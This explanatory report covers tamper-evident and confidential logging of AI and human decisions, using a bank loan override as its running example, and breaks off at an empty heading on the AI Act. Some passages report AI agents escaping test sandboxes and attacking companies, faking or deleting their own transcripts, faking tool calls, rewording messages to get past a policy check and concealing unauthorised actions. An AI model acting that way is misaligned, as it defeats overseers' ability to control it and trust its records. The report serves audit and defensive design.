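# Security and privacy of logs that record human and AI decisions

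## What the logs contain and what can go wrong with them

A judgment log records what an AI system recommended or did and what a person decided about it. Organisations keep these logs so that, when a decision turns out badly or somebody disputes it, others can work out what happened and who is accountable. They need them wherever an AI system contributes to decisions about people's money, health or safety while an employee has the final say. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), for example, proposes that a panel awarding grants record its decision separately from the AI's scores and log any disagreement with them. In a pilot of an AI system for disaster warnings, municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. The developers logged every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources, and the staff's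 trust ratings rose to an average of 4.4 out of 5, according to *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026).

An entry is one item in the log and covers one recommendation, action or human decision. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI and usually keeps the log, and the reviewer is the person who approves, rejects or overrides what the AI proposes. Some AI systems are agents, which carry out a series of actions themselves, such as sending emails or changing records. The harness, a term from *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), is the software that runs an agent, carries out its requests to use tools and usually writes its log.

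### The loan entry

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications but leaves the final decision to its loan officers. The system recommends refusing a loan. An officer reads the papers, disagrees, overrides the recommendation at 14:02 and writes down why. The bank's software stores this as entry 5 in a log that holds 8 entries by the end of the day.

| Field | Content of entry 5 | Whom it identifies |
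|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 | Nobody by itself; the officer, for anyone who has the staff rota |
| Model version | Credit model 3.2 | Nobody |
| Input | Application form, bank statements, letter from the employer | The applicant, the manager who signed the letter, people named in the statements |
| Recommendation and score | Refuse; 31% estimated risk of default | The applicant |
| Reviewer | Staff number | The officer |
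| Decision | Override | The officer and the applicant |
| Reason | "Income fell while she cared for her father after his stroke. Back on full pay since June." | The applicant and her father |
| Resulting action | Loan approved, offer sent | The applicant |

Software can fill in most of these fields automatically, but a person has to write the reason. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, in which a system captures events automatically, from active record-keeping, in which a person has to supply what the system cannot capture. The officer's two sentences are the only explanation of why the bank made the loan against the AI's advice, but they also disclose the illness of a man who may never have dealt with the bank.

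Log formats vary in practice, but in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a common core of an event number, a time, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, its data and its deployment, and a free-form field for details. For approvals, they would also record who owns the decision, the grounds for it, what it covers and under what conditions.

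An entry can contain every field and still not be useful. If the officer had typed "policy exception" as the reason, all eight fields would be present, but a later reader would learn almost nothing. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested this on his own record format, and the automatic check accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank. He also examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding, but the result suggests that formulaic reasons are common even where the law requires specific ones.

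### Who wants the log

The bank's managers are usually the first to read the log. They can see how often and how quickly each officer overrides the AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends the same kind of monitoring for public officials. It treats approvals that come too quickly for anyone to have checked the case, or an official who never overrides the system, as evidence that human oversight is only nominal. Engineers also read logs to diagnose failures.

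Outside the bank, regulators want to know whether it follows the rules, and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. Auditors test specific claims the bank makes, such as that an officer reviews every refusal. Courts may need the log to settle who is liable for a loss. Brandes explains that when an American court reviews a government agency's action, it judges the action on the grounds the agency gave at the time and distrusts reasons given later. A record made at the time of the decision is therefore far more valuable than a good explanation afterwards. The applicant has an interest too, because if the officer had followed the AI and refused her, she could hardly contest the refusal without knowing what the system had recommended and on what information.

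These readers need different information. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an auditor needs policy versions and permissions, whereas a person affected by an action may need only a description of it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to have an error corrected. Giving everyone the complete log exposes too much, but giving everyone a short summary may leave out the detail that somebody needs in order to object.

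*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence, checking them against policy and assigning responsibility. At the bank, auditability depends on how the engineers built the lending software, and an examiner who investigates entry 5 is auditing. Accountability requires that she can establish whether the override broke the lending policy and, if it did, who is responsible.

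Shi and DiFranzo ask for more than that. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, they hold that somebody is accountable only to a forum that can question them, judge them and require correction or some other consequence. They see a log as at most evidence in that procedure. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37, but a way for people to contest what an agent had done in only one. The count covers what developers and researchers publish, so private controls may be better. Still, the gap is wide enough that a well-kept log should not be treated as sufficient for accountability. A log can provide good evidence, but it can fail to do so in four ways.

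### Someone changes the entry

Suppose the borrower stops paying and the bank's managers want to know why the officer overrode the AI. If the software lets staff edit old entries, the officer can replace the original reason with a better one. An administrator, who has direct access to the database, can change "override" to "accept" or change the recorded time. The operator has a motive to alter the log when a regulator or a court asks for it, and it employs the administrators. An outside attacker would first have to gain an administrator's access. An AI agent can rewrite the record of its own actions if the harness lets it write to the log files.

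A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written. The basic tool for checking this is the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use in their prototype, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing 14:02 to 14:03 in entry 5 flips about half of those bits. An auditor who noted the hash last week can therefore recalculate it today to see whether the entry has changed. Nobody can work out the entry by reversing the calculation, but anyone can guess a short or predictable input, hash the guess and compare the hashes.

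A hash stored next to its log entry protects very little, because whoever alters the entry can replace the hash with a new one that matches. The hash has to be stored where that person cannot reach it. Hash chains and Merkle trees link the hashes of many entries, so fewer hashes have to be kept safe. Few developers of agent systems take these measures. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

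### Nobody writes the entry

Now suppose the officer approves the loan by telephone and enters nothing. The day's log has 7 entries, numbered 1 to 7, and every hash matches because none of the entries has changed since the software stored it. The numbering has no gap because the missing decision never had a number. The log has integrity but lacks completeness, which means that it contains every event it should. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Testing for completeness therefore requires another source of information about what happened.

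The operator can keep events out of the log more easily than anyone else, because it decides what the software records. A bank can hide overrides without falsifying any record if it logs only refusals. An administrator can switch logging off during maintenance, and an attacker who has broken in can switch it off to avoid leaving a trace. An AI agent can act through a tool that the harness does not monitor. In a theoretical model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, an agent can choose to conceal an unauthorised action, and more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage more thorough concealment of the rest. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises the model.

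Logs can also be incomplete without bad faith. According to Nian and colleagues, the records that agent systems keep today often omit retries, fallbacks and approvals because the developers did not treat them as separate events. They describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the customer data the agent read and the email it finally sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the message was ordinary or had been reworded to get round the rule. Similarly, if a log shows that an agent queried a database but not what it asked or what came back, nobody can reconstruct the event.

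### Someone forges the entry

Entry 5 carries the officer's staff number, but this does not prove that the officer made the decision. A colleague may have used the officer's unlocked computer, or an attacker may have used a stolen password. A database administrator can add an entry under any name. A bank that discovers before an inspection that nobody reviewed last month's refusals can create the missing reviews in bulk. These are all failures of authenticity, the property that an entry comes from the person or system it names.

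AI agents make this failure easier because they often record the approvals for their own actions, as Zhao and colleagues note. In a case they constructed for teaching, an agent emails a document to a press address, and its log contains a confirmation under an employee's name. A separate server issues the firm's permissions, and its log contains none for that email. The agent's log establishes only that the agent's own interface registered a confirmation under the employee's account.

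The standard protection is a digital signature, which uses a matching pair of long numbers: a private key that only the officer controls, perhaps on a staff card, and a public key that anyone may have. The card calculates a signature from the private key and the hash of the entry. An examiner can then use the public key to confirm that this private key signed exactly this entry. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature copied from another entry fails because that entry has a different hash. A signature therefore protects integrity as well as authenticity, but only if the officer alone controls the private key. If the harness holds that key and signs on the officer's behalf, a forged approval will also carry a valid signature.

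An authentic record can still be false. The officer can sign a reason that he invented, or enter it a week late with an earlier time. Brandes argues that the time in a record is just another statement in it, and a false record passes any check limited to the record itself. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

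### The wrong person reads the entry

The last failure is a loss of confidentiality, which leaves the log unchanged. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to see an entry can see it. Entry 5 contains plenty that others could misuse. Most of it is personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The father's stroke is personal data about both him and his daughter. The officer's staff number is also personal data, since the bank can look up whose it is. The credit model's version number, on its own, is not personal data.

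Encryption is the usual defence. It scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them, and a thief who steals a disk of encrypted entries gets nothing useful without it. Hashes and signatures do not hide data. Ojewale and colleagues leave confidentiality out of their prototype and tell anyone who logs sensitive material to add encryption and access controls. Encryption is weaker against authorised users because the software decrypts the data for them, so an administrator can browse the entries and a loan officer can look up a neighbour.

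Outside attackers try to look like such people. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that in the autumn of 2026 an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor, a maker of programming software, had issued to its supplier Fireworks AI. The key gave access to records of what coding agents had done. Those records still contained passwords and similar credentials (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*), which led to a tampered program appearing in Cursor's marketplace. Notion, which makes note-taking software, traced the exposure of users' conversations with its AI to the same supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026), Warp, whose software directs coding agents, disclosed in October that an attack on a supplier had exposed agents' decision logs, and its chief executive estimated that roughly 1% of users might be affected.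 In all three cases, the exposure came through another company that held the data or a key to them. AI agents can also be intruders. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* attributes unauthorised access to one of the company's internal tools to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment.

The operator can breach confidentiality simply by using the log for a new purpose. For example, a bank that recorded its officers' decisions for the regulator may start using the records to rank the officers by speed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting in Valencia in March 2026, where thirty experts called the underlying problem a paradox. An organisation may have to log who used an AI system and their exchanges with it in order to trace the system's errors, but this logging can itself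 amount to surveillance. The paper gives the example of a medical agent. Its mistakes could be catastrophic, so someone must be able to audit it, but the records kept for the audit may hold intimate details about patients.

### Four views on protecting the log

Measures that help with one failure can make another worse. If the bank deposits a copy of its log with an outside auditor, it can no longer rewrite entry 5 unnoticed, but thieves have a second copy to target. Deleting the reason field would protect the privacy of the applicant's father, but it would leave the auditor with an override that nobody can explain. Jenkins and colleagues list several promising remedies, including cryptographic integrity checks, role-based access, limits on how long data are kept, and selective disclosure. They doubt that engineering alone can settle how to balance these remedies.

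People who work on the problem tend to favor one of four approaches. Some want outsiders to be able to check the log, so that nobody has to trust the bank when it says entry 5 is unchanged. Others rely on institutional controls, such as restricting access, dividing duties among staff and punishing tampering by law. Those who worry most about exposure would record less and delete it sooner, since that leaves less to steal. Some cryptographers would have the bank prove particular facts about the log, such as that an officer reviewed every refusal, without showing anyone the entries.

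## The view that outsiders must be able to check the log

If the override in entry 5 turns out to have been careless, the bank has a motive to alter the entry, and its administrators can alter it. The regulator, the court and the applicant usually see the entry months later, in whatever form the bank provides. People who want outsiders to be able to check the log conclude that no check should depend on the word of the party with the most to gain from a change.

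By this argument, an honest bank needs an outside check as much as its critics do. Suppose the log is an ordinary database and nobody has touched entry 5. The bank can say that the entry is unchanged, but it would say the same if an administrator had rewritten it last week. Without an outside check, the bank cannot show that it is telling the truth.

AI agents are a further reason for outside checks, because they can tamper with records of their own conduct. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, reports that OpenAI's models got around their isolation during the company's security tests in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The groups also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the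 transcripts, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records the agents can reach.

Moving the log to another department of the bank would keep it away from the agents and the loan officers, but as Brömme points out, an examiner would still have to trust the operator. Similarly, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent recording itself can produce useful data for engineers but cannot give a third party non-repudiation, which is proof that the author of a record cannot later disown.

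### Linking the entries in a hash chain

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it. The software joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the result:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. At the bank, h₁ depends on entry 1 and h₂ on entries 1 and 2. The last hash of the day, h₈, depends on all eight entries.

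Suppose the officer later changes the reason in entry 5. An examiner who recalculates the chain gets values that match the stored h₁ to h₄ but not the stored h₅. If the officer has also replaced the stored h₅, the mismatch moves to h₆, because the software calculated h₆ from the old h₅. He has to replace h₅ to h₈ to make the chain match again. Deleting entry 5, or swapping it with entry 6, breaks the chain in the same way.

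The comparison works only if both sides hash exactly the same bytes. If one system writes the time as 14:02 and another as 14:02:00, the hashes differ although nobody has tampered with anything. Brömme therefore treats a fixed format for entries as a security measure. Without one, a bank could also blame a real alteration on formatting. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for AI agents that uses a binary format with set rules for the order of fields and the encoding of numbers.

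A more serious weakness is that calculating the chain requires no secret. An administrator who holds the whole log can change entry 5 and rerun the bank's own software over entries 5 to 8. The new chain will be consistent, and a laptop could do the same for a million entries in seconds. A hash chain therefore exposes a determined insider only with the help of something the insider cannot reach, such as a copy of h₈ that somebody else holds or a secret that no longer exists.

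Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of agent logs by how the logs are built, which only partly covers whether outsiders can check them. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the system does not let anyone delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them. Level 2 adds a hash chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures on entries or batches, which let a third party verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. The scale does not consider who holds the signing key. A bank that holds its own key can rewrite an entry, recalculate the chain and sign the result, and its log would still be at level 3.

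### Keys that the logging machine destroys

One way to put a secret key beyond an insider's reach is to destroy it after use. The key and the data are used together to calculate a message authentication code, a fingerprint of the data. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code.

In the morning, the bank's logging machine and an outside auditor share a key, k₁. The machine uses k₁ to calculate the code for entry 1, then hashes k₁ to get k₂ and erases k₁. It repeats these steps with k₂ for entry 2, and so on. By three o'clock it has written six entries and holds only k₇.

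An intruder who takes over the machine at that moment can read k₇ and calculate every later key. He cannot reverse the hash to recover k₅, so he cannot produce a valid code for an altered entry 5. The auditor kept k₁ and can derive all the keys from it to check all the codes. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method of this kind for sensitive logs on machines that an attacker might capture. The method needs little computing power. An attacker cannot read entries written before the capture, and cannot alter or destroy them unnoticed. The method does not protect entries written after the capture, because the attacker then controls the keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise accept that no log on an AI agent's machine can guarantee that new entries are true once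 somebody fully controls the machine.

The method works well against a bank that was honest in June and has a reason to cheat in December, because by then the June keys are gone. It does not stop a bank that copied k₁ on the first morning. The auditor could also misuse k₁, since anyone who can check these codes can forge them. Digital signatures with changing keys let the auditor check the log without being able to forge entries, but the bank must still erase its old private keys.

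### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

Hash chains are also awkward for an examiner who should see only entry 5. To check it against h₈, she needs h₄ and the full text of entries 5 to 8, which include three other loan decisions. The bank could keep those decisions private by chaining hashes of the entries instead of their text. But she would still need one hash for every later entry, which could mean almost a million hashes in a log of a million entries.

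A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. Here m₅ is the hash of entry 5, m₅₋₆ is the hash of m₅ and m₆ joined together, and so on up the tree. The eight entries give eight hashes, then four, then two, and finally the top hash m₁₋₈. If the examiner already has a trustworthy copy of m₁₋₈, the bank can show her entry 5 and three hashes from the tree.

| The examiner calculates | From what she has | And what the bank supplies |
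|---|---|---|
| m₅ | Entry 5 | – |
| m₅₋₆ | m₅ | m₆ |
| m₅₋₈ | m₅₋₆ | m₇₋₈ |
| m₁₋₈ | m₅₋₈ | m₁₋₄ |

If her result equals the m₁₋₈ she holds, this exact entry was in the log when the bank calculated the top hash. If the officer has altered the entry, the result differs. The three hashes form an inclusion proof, which is 96 bytes long with SHA-256. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The examiner doesn't read any other applicant's file, although under EU law even a hash may count as personal data.

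She may also want to know whether the bank has rewritten anything since her last visit. Suppose she noted the top hash at three o'clock, when the log held six entries. That hash, m₁₋₆, combines m₁₋₄ with m₅₋₆. In the evening the log holds eight entries, and the bank gives her m₁₋₈ and a consistency proof made up of m₁₋₄, m₅₋₆ and m₇₋₈. She recalculates the afternoon's top hash from the first two hashes in the proof, and the evening's from all three. If both match, the bank has only added entries since the afternoon, without changing or reordering the first six. If the officer altered entry 5 at four o'clock, the bank would fail one of the checks, because it can send only one m₅₋₆, and the afternoon check needs the old value while the evening check needs the new one.

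Crosby and Wallach published a design for tamper-evident logging in 2009, and Nian and colleagues base their cryptography on it. The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for exposing false website certificates. Browsers accept a website as genuine because a certification authority has issued a certificate for it, but an authority can issue one to an impostor. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, specified public logs of certificates so that anyone can audit both the authorities and the logs.

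Not all of this works for a loan log. Certificates are public, so the owner of a website can search the logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in the site's name, but a loan applicant cannot search the bank's confidential log for decisions about her. The same mathematics works for a loan log, but the bank has to arrange for somebody to do the checking.

### Giving the top hash to someone else

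All these checks assume that the examiner has a top hash that the bank could not replace. Operators usually provide one in a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and top hash that they give to an outside party. For example, the bank could send its auditor a checkpoint every evening. One checkpoint might state that the log holds 8 entries and has the top hash m₁₋₈. It contains no details about any applicant. If the bank later produces a log that is inconsistent with the checkpoint, the signed checkpoint is evidence against it. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, proposes this arrangement for companies that keep their own logs. He notes that signing each record separately is not enough, because the operator can still delete, reorder or backdate records.

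A time-stamping service adds independent evidence of the date. It receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Brömme traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who wanted to make it hard to backdate digital documents. He notes that a timestamp proves only that the data existed no later than the stated time. If the service stamps the bank's checkpoint at 18:00, entry 5 existed by then, but the officer may still have written it at 17:55 and entered 14:02 as the time.

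An operator can also anchor the hash by publishing it on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together and that no single company can easily rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only the 32-byte hash of each batch and a link to the previous one on the chain, and keep the entries in separate encrypted storage.

| Where the top hash goes | Whom the examiner has to trust | What it adds |
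|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the bank | The bank | Exposes accidents and clumsy edits |
| The bank's auditor | The auditor, to keep its copy and not help the bank | The bank cannot rewrite old entries alone |
| A time-stamping service | The service's clock and signing key | A latest possible date |
| A log run by a third party | The third party and those who audit it | One history for many readers |
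| A public blockchain | The network, to stay available and unaltered | No need to agree on a trusted party beforehand |

The last advantage matters in disputes between strangers. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company has its own log and a reason to blame the others, and they may never have agreed on a neutral record keeper. A public blockchain can fill that role without prior agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a time-stamping service or a third party's log may be simpler and cheaper for parties who already share an auditor. A bank and its regulator are in that position, so a blockchain would add little to the checks on entry 5.

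Anchoring does not preserve the log. If the bank loses its copy of entry 5, the blockchain still shows that a log existed, but nobody can recover the officer's reason from a hash.

Brömme combines these parts into a general procedure. The operator captures an event, converts it to a fixed format, hashes it, anchors the hash and keeps a certificate that lets an auditor verify the original later. He advises against treating every event alike. At the bank, the software might anchor overrides immediately and routine acceptances in the evening batch. He also warns that hashes may reach a blockchain in a different order from the events, because fees and network delays affect when each arrives. Anyone who needs the order has to rely on sequence numbers in the entries. Brömme's paper presents a design without a performance or security test, but the components are familiar.

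### Attacks that remain

Even with a chain or a tree, an administrator can cut off the end of the log. Suppose entries 7 and 8 record two loans that the bank wants to hide. If the administrator deletes both, the log ends at entry 6, the hashes h₁ to h₆ still match and the entry numbers have no gap. A checkpoint exposes the deletion because it records that the log held 8 entries, but it doesn't protect entries written since the last checkpoint. If the bank sends one at 18:00 every day, an administrator can remove the afternoon's entries at 17:55.

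More frequent checkpoints shorten this window, but the bank could hold one back until it had altered the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an outsider has to check that the hashes arrive on schedule. Their software also combines each batch's top hash, Mₜ, with the previous result, so that Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). If the operator removes an entire batch, the next recorded result no longer matches the log.

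A bank could also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for the applicant's lawyer. In the regulator's log, entry 5 gives a careful reason for the override, while the lawyer's log has the original entry. Each log has its own valid hashes and signed checkpoints, so neither reader notices anything wrong. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) calls this equivocation when the organisation running a shared log does it.

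Readers can find out whether the bank kept two versions of the log by comparing checkpoints. Two checkpoints signed by the bank that both cover 8 entries but have different top hashes prove that it did. If the checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, the readers can ask for a consistency proof. Readers who do not know of each other cannot compare checkpoints, so some designs use witnesses, which are independent parties that countersign a checkpoint after confirming that it extends the last one they saw. One draft submitted to the IETF has independent witnesses countersign the top hashes of logs for individual AI agents. A public blockchain has a similar effect because everyone who knows which account belongs to the bank can look up the same hash.

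Finally, someone may steal the bank's signing key. The thief can then sign false entries and checkpoints in the bank's name, but cannot change the checkpoints that the auditor already holds. A dishonest bank might also use a theft, real or invented, to disown an embarrassing checkpoint. An independent timestamp can counter this by showing that the checkpoint existed before the alleged theft.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would require operators to keep signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key, and to replace the keys at least once a year. Brömme suggests splitting the key so that several people or machines have to cooperate to sign. Both measures make theft harder, but an intruder who controls the logging software may not need to steal the key, since he can send false entries to be signed.

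None of these remedies helps if nobody looks at the checkpoints. Brömme proposes that a monitoring program regularly recheck stored entries against their anchored hashes and anchor its own reports. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators deposit money that anyone who proves tampering could claim. They have not built this, but it addresses a practical weakness of the whole approach, since being allowed to check does not give anyone a reason to do it.

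### What it costs and how well it works

This kind of checking adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report results from Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's requests to use tools, checks them against policy and writes signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of requests were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The 8.3 milliseconds include network communication and the policy check, so the logging alone must take less.

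Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the logging separately, on simulated agents that performed 10,000 actions in each of 30 runs. Their complete system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain text logging. The protection and the more detailed format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to a typical event. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and prepare a blockchain transaction. A million loan decisions would therefore need between five and six minutes of extra computing time, most of it for closing batches, and 240 megabytes of extra storage. In a real system, the researchers would submit the blockchain transactions in the background.

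The cost of anchoring depends mainly on the network. The paper's projected cost of anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 is $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a secondary network that settles its transactions there. These figures assume particular fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. On the same assumptions, a bank that anchored one checkpoint a day would pay about $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than a dollar a year on the secondary network.

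To see which protections catch which attacks, the authors tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

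Plain logs revealed none of the attacks, and the system raised no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the final entry, because each entry's hash is stored in the next entry and the final entry has no next entry.

The authors ran each detection test once, on a log they had generated themselves. The 100% figures mostly confirm that the software does what the mathematics implies, and do not estimate how often a bank would catch a dishonest administrator. An attacker who takes over the machine can still delete the end of the log unless another copy exists elsewhere. The authors did not compare their system with a time-stamping service or signed checkpoints without a blockchain, so the study does not show whether the blockchain is worth having. They explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since their software cannot protect an event that never reaches it.

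### The draft standards

Outsiders can check logs from many companies only if the companies use common formats. The most developed foundation for these is SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust), an architecture by Birkholz and colleagues that the IETF published as a proposed standard in June 2026. It is designed mainly for statements about software, such as reports of security flaws. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which acts rather like a notary. The service checks the statement against its rules, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt.

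The receipt has to support an inclusion proof, but support for consistency proofs is optional. In a judgment log, an inclusion proof can show that entry 5 is in the log, but not that the regulator and the applicant's lawyer are looking at the same log, so someone still has to compare what the service shows different people.

Emirdag adapts SCITT to AI agents and includes credit decisions among the actions an operator would have to record. In the April 2026 version of his draft, the operator, here a bank, signs each record and sends it to an independent custodian. The record's chain hash covers its content, the previous chain hash, the time of the action and the agent's identifier. The custodian checks that the record has the next number and the right previous hash. It also rejects any record whose stated capture time is more than five minutes before the bank sent it. A bank that invents a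 June decision in December could therefore still enter June as the time of the action, but the capture time and the custodian's receipt would both show December.

One practical drawback of the design is that the bank has to finish each record before it can complete the next one for the same agent. The design also relies heavily on the custodian's independence. If the bank and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or change records, and an examiner who has only the custodian's receipts cannot tell. Emirdag calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". Independent witnesses would make collusion harder, since the bank would have to persuade more people to collude.

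Emirdag's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its author renews it. He issued a new version in October 2026. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed it among 39 related documents, none marked as adopted by the working group. More than a dozen of these concern records of what AI agents do, and they overlap. Mih's *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (2026), last revised on 24 November, proposes another record format. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), also a draft, claims only that its receipts provide a tamper-evident record of the action, the rule and the verdict. They do not certify that the agent acted wisely or that its information was true.

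Outside that group, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a draft format that requires a hash chain but leaves signatures optional. An operator could change an unsigned log in this format and recalculate its hashes, so an outside checkpoint would still be necessary. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on forming a working group on auditing agents, but the IETF declined in July 2026. A bank that wants to let outsiders check its AI decisions can therefore use a published standard for receipts, but it has to choose a record format that may still change.

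## The view that access controls and legal duties are enough

A bank can protect its log before a standard record format exists. It already controls who can open customer accounts, move money and change software, and it can control access to entry 5 in the same way. Some people would therefore keep the log inside the bank, limit what each employee can do with it and rely on the law to punish anyone who tampers with it.

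This approach is cheap because the bank already has staff accounts, permissions and internal auditors. It also keeps applicants' files away from other companies, which matters because the breaches of autumn 2026 showed how often attackers get in through a supplier. This second advantage is a reason to avoid sharing the entries themselves, but it doesn't count against external checkpoints.

The bank can also correct mistakes in an in-house log. If the officer typed his reason into the wrong applicant's file, the bank can fix the entry, and it can remove the mention of the father's stroke if the law requires that. Once outsiders hold hashes that depend on the original text, the bank has to explain every correction, and erasing text becomes even harder.

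American federal courts have long experience with records that a business keeps about itself. They admit such a record under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence if someone with knowledge of the event supplied the information at about the time it happened, the business routinely kept such records, and a qualified witness or a written certification confirms these facts. The other side can still argue that the record is untrustworthy, but the bank does not need a hash chain to get entry 5 admitted.

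Tampering can also be a crime. Under US federal law, anyone who falsifies or destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. An officer who tampered with a log to hide one careless override would risk far more than he could gain.

### Access controls for the loan log

The main control is separation of duties, which means that the people who make decisions, the software that logs them and the people who administer the log have different powers. At the bank, the division might look like this:

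| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Submit decisions and read entries on his own cases | Change or delete an entry |
| Lending software | Add entries | Change or delete an entry |
| Log administrator | Maintain the storage and restore backups | Decide loans or grant permissions |
| Security team | Grant and withdraw permissions | Read or write entries |
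| Internal auditor | Read every entry | Change anything |

The officer cannot rewrite his reason for the override, and neither can a colleague who finds his computer unlocked. The officer would need help from a log administrator, who gains nothing from the change. If the storage system also blocks edits that the security team hasn't approved, he needs help from two people. If one employee in 20 would agree to falsify a record, and the two decide independently, the chance that both agree is 1 in 400. That chance could be much higher if a senior manager orders both of them to do it.

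Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the permissions needed for the job. An employee who collects overdue payments needs to know that the bank approved the loan, but not that the applicant's father had a stroke. Unlike hashes, access controls let the bank hide the reason field from her and limit loan officers to their assigned cases, so that they can't look up a neighbour.

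Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. It once required special optical discs, but software now enforces the same rule on ordinary disks. If the officer made a mistake in entry 5, the bank corrects it in a later entry and leaves the original in place. Some products let a specially authorised administrator remove the lock, while others let nobody shorten it, including the customer. The stricter kind protects better against tampering, but the bank loses the freedom to erase, which was one of the attractions of an in-house log. The lock also doesn't prove which log is genuine. The bank could copy all eight entries to new storage, alter entry 5 on the way and show the regulator the copy.

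Every such system needs emergency access. If the log storage fails at night, an engineer may need unrestricted access to repair it. The bank can require a second person's approval, issue a password that expires after an hour, and record every command the engineer types. It has to send that recording to a separate system, because the engineer could otherwise erase it. Someone then has to check the commands against the fault the engineer was supposed to repair.

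Finally, the bank can log who reads the log. Each time somebody opens entry 5, the system stores the time, the reader's staff number and the stated purpose. If a loan officer opens a case that nobody assigned to him, the security team gets an alert. The access log discourages snooping, but it needs an administrator too. The bank can give that job to another team and have its auditors check both, but an examiner still has to trust some group of the bank's employees.

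### What the AI Act requires

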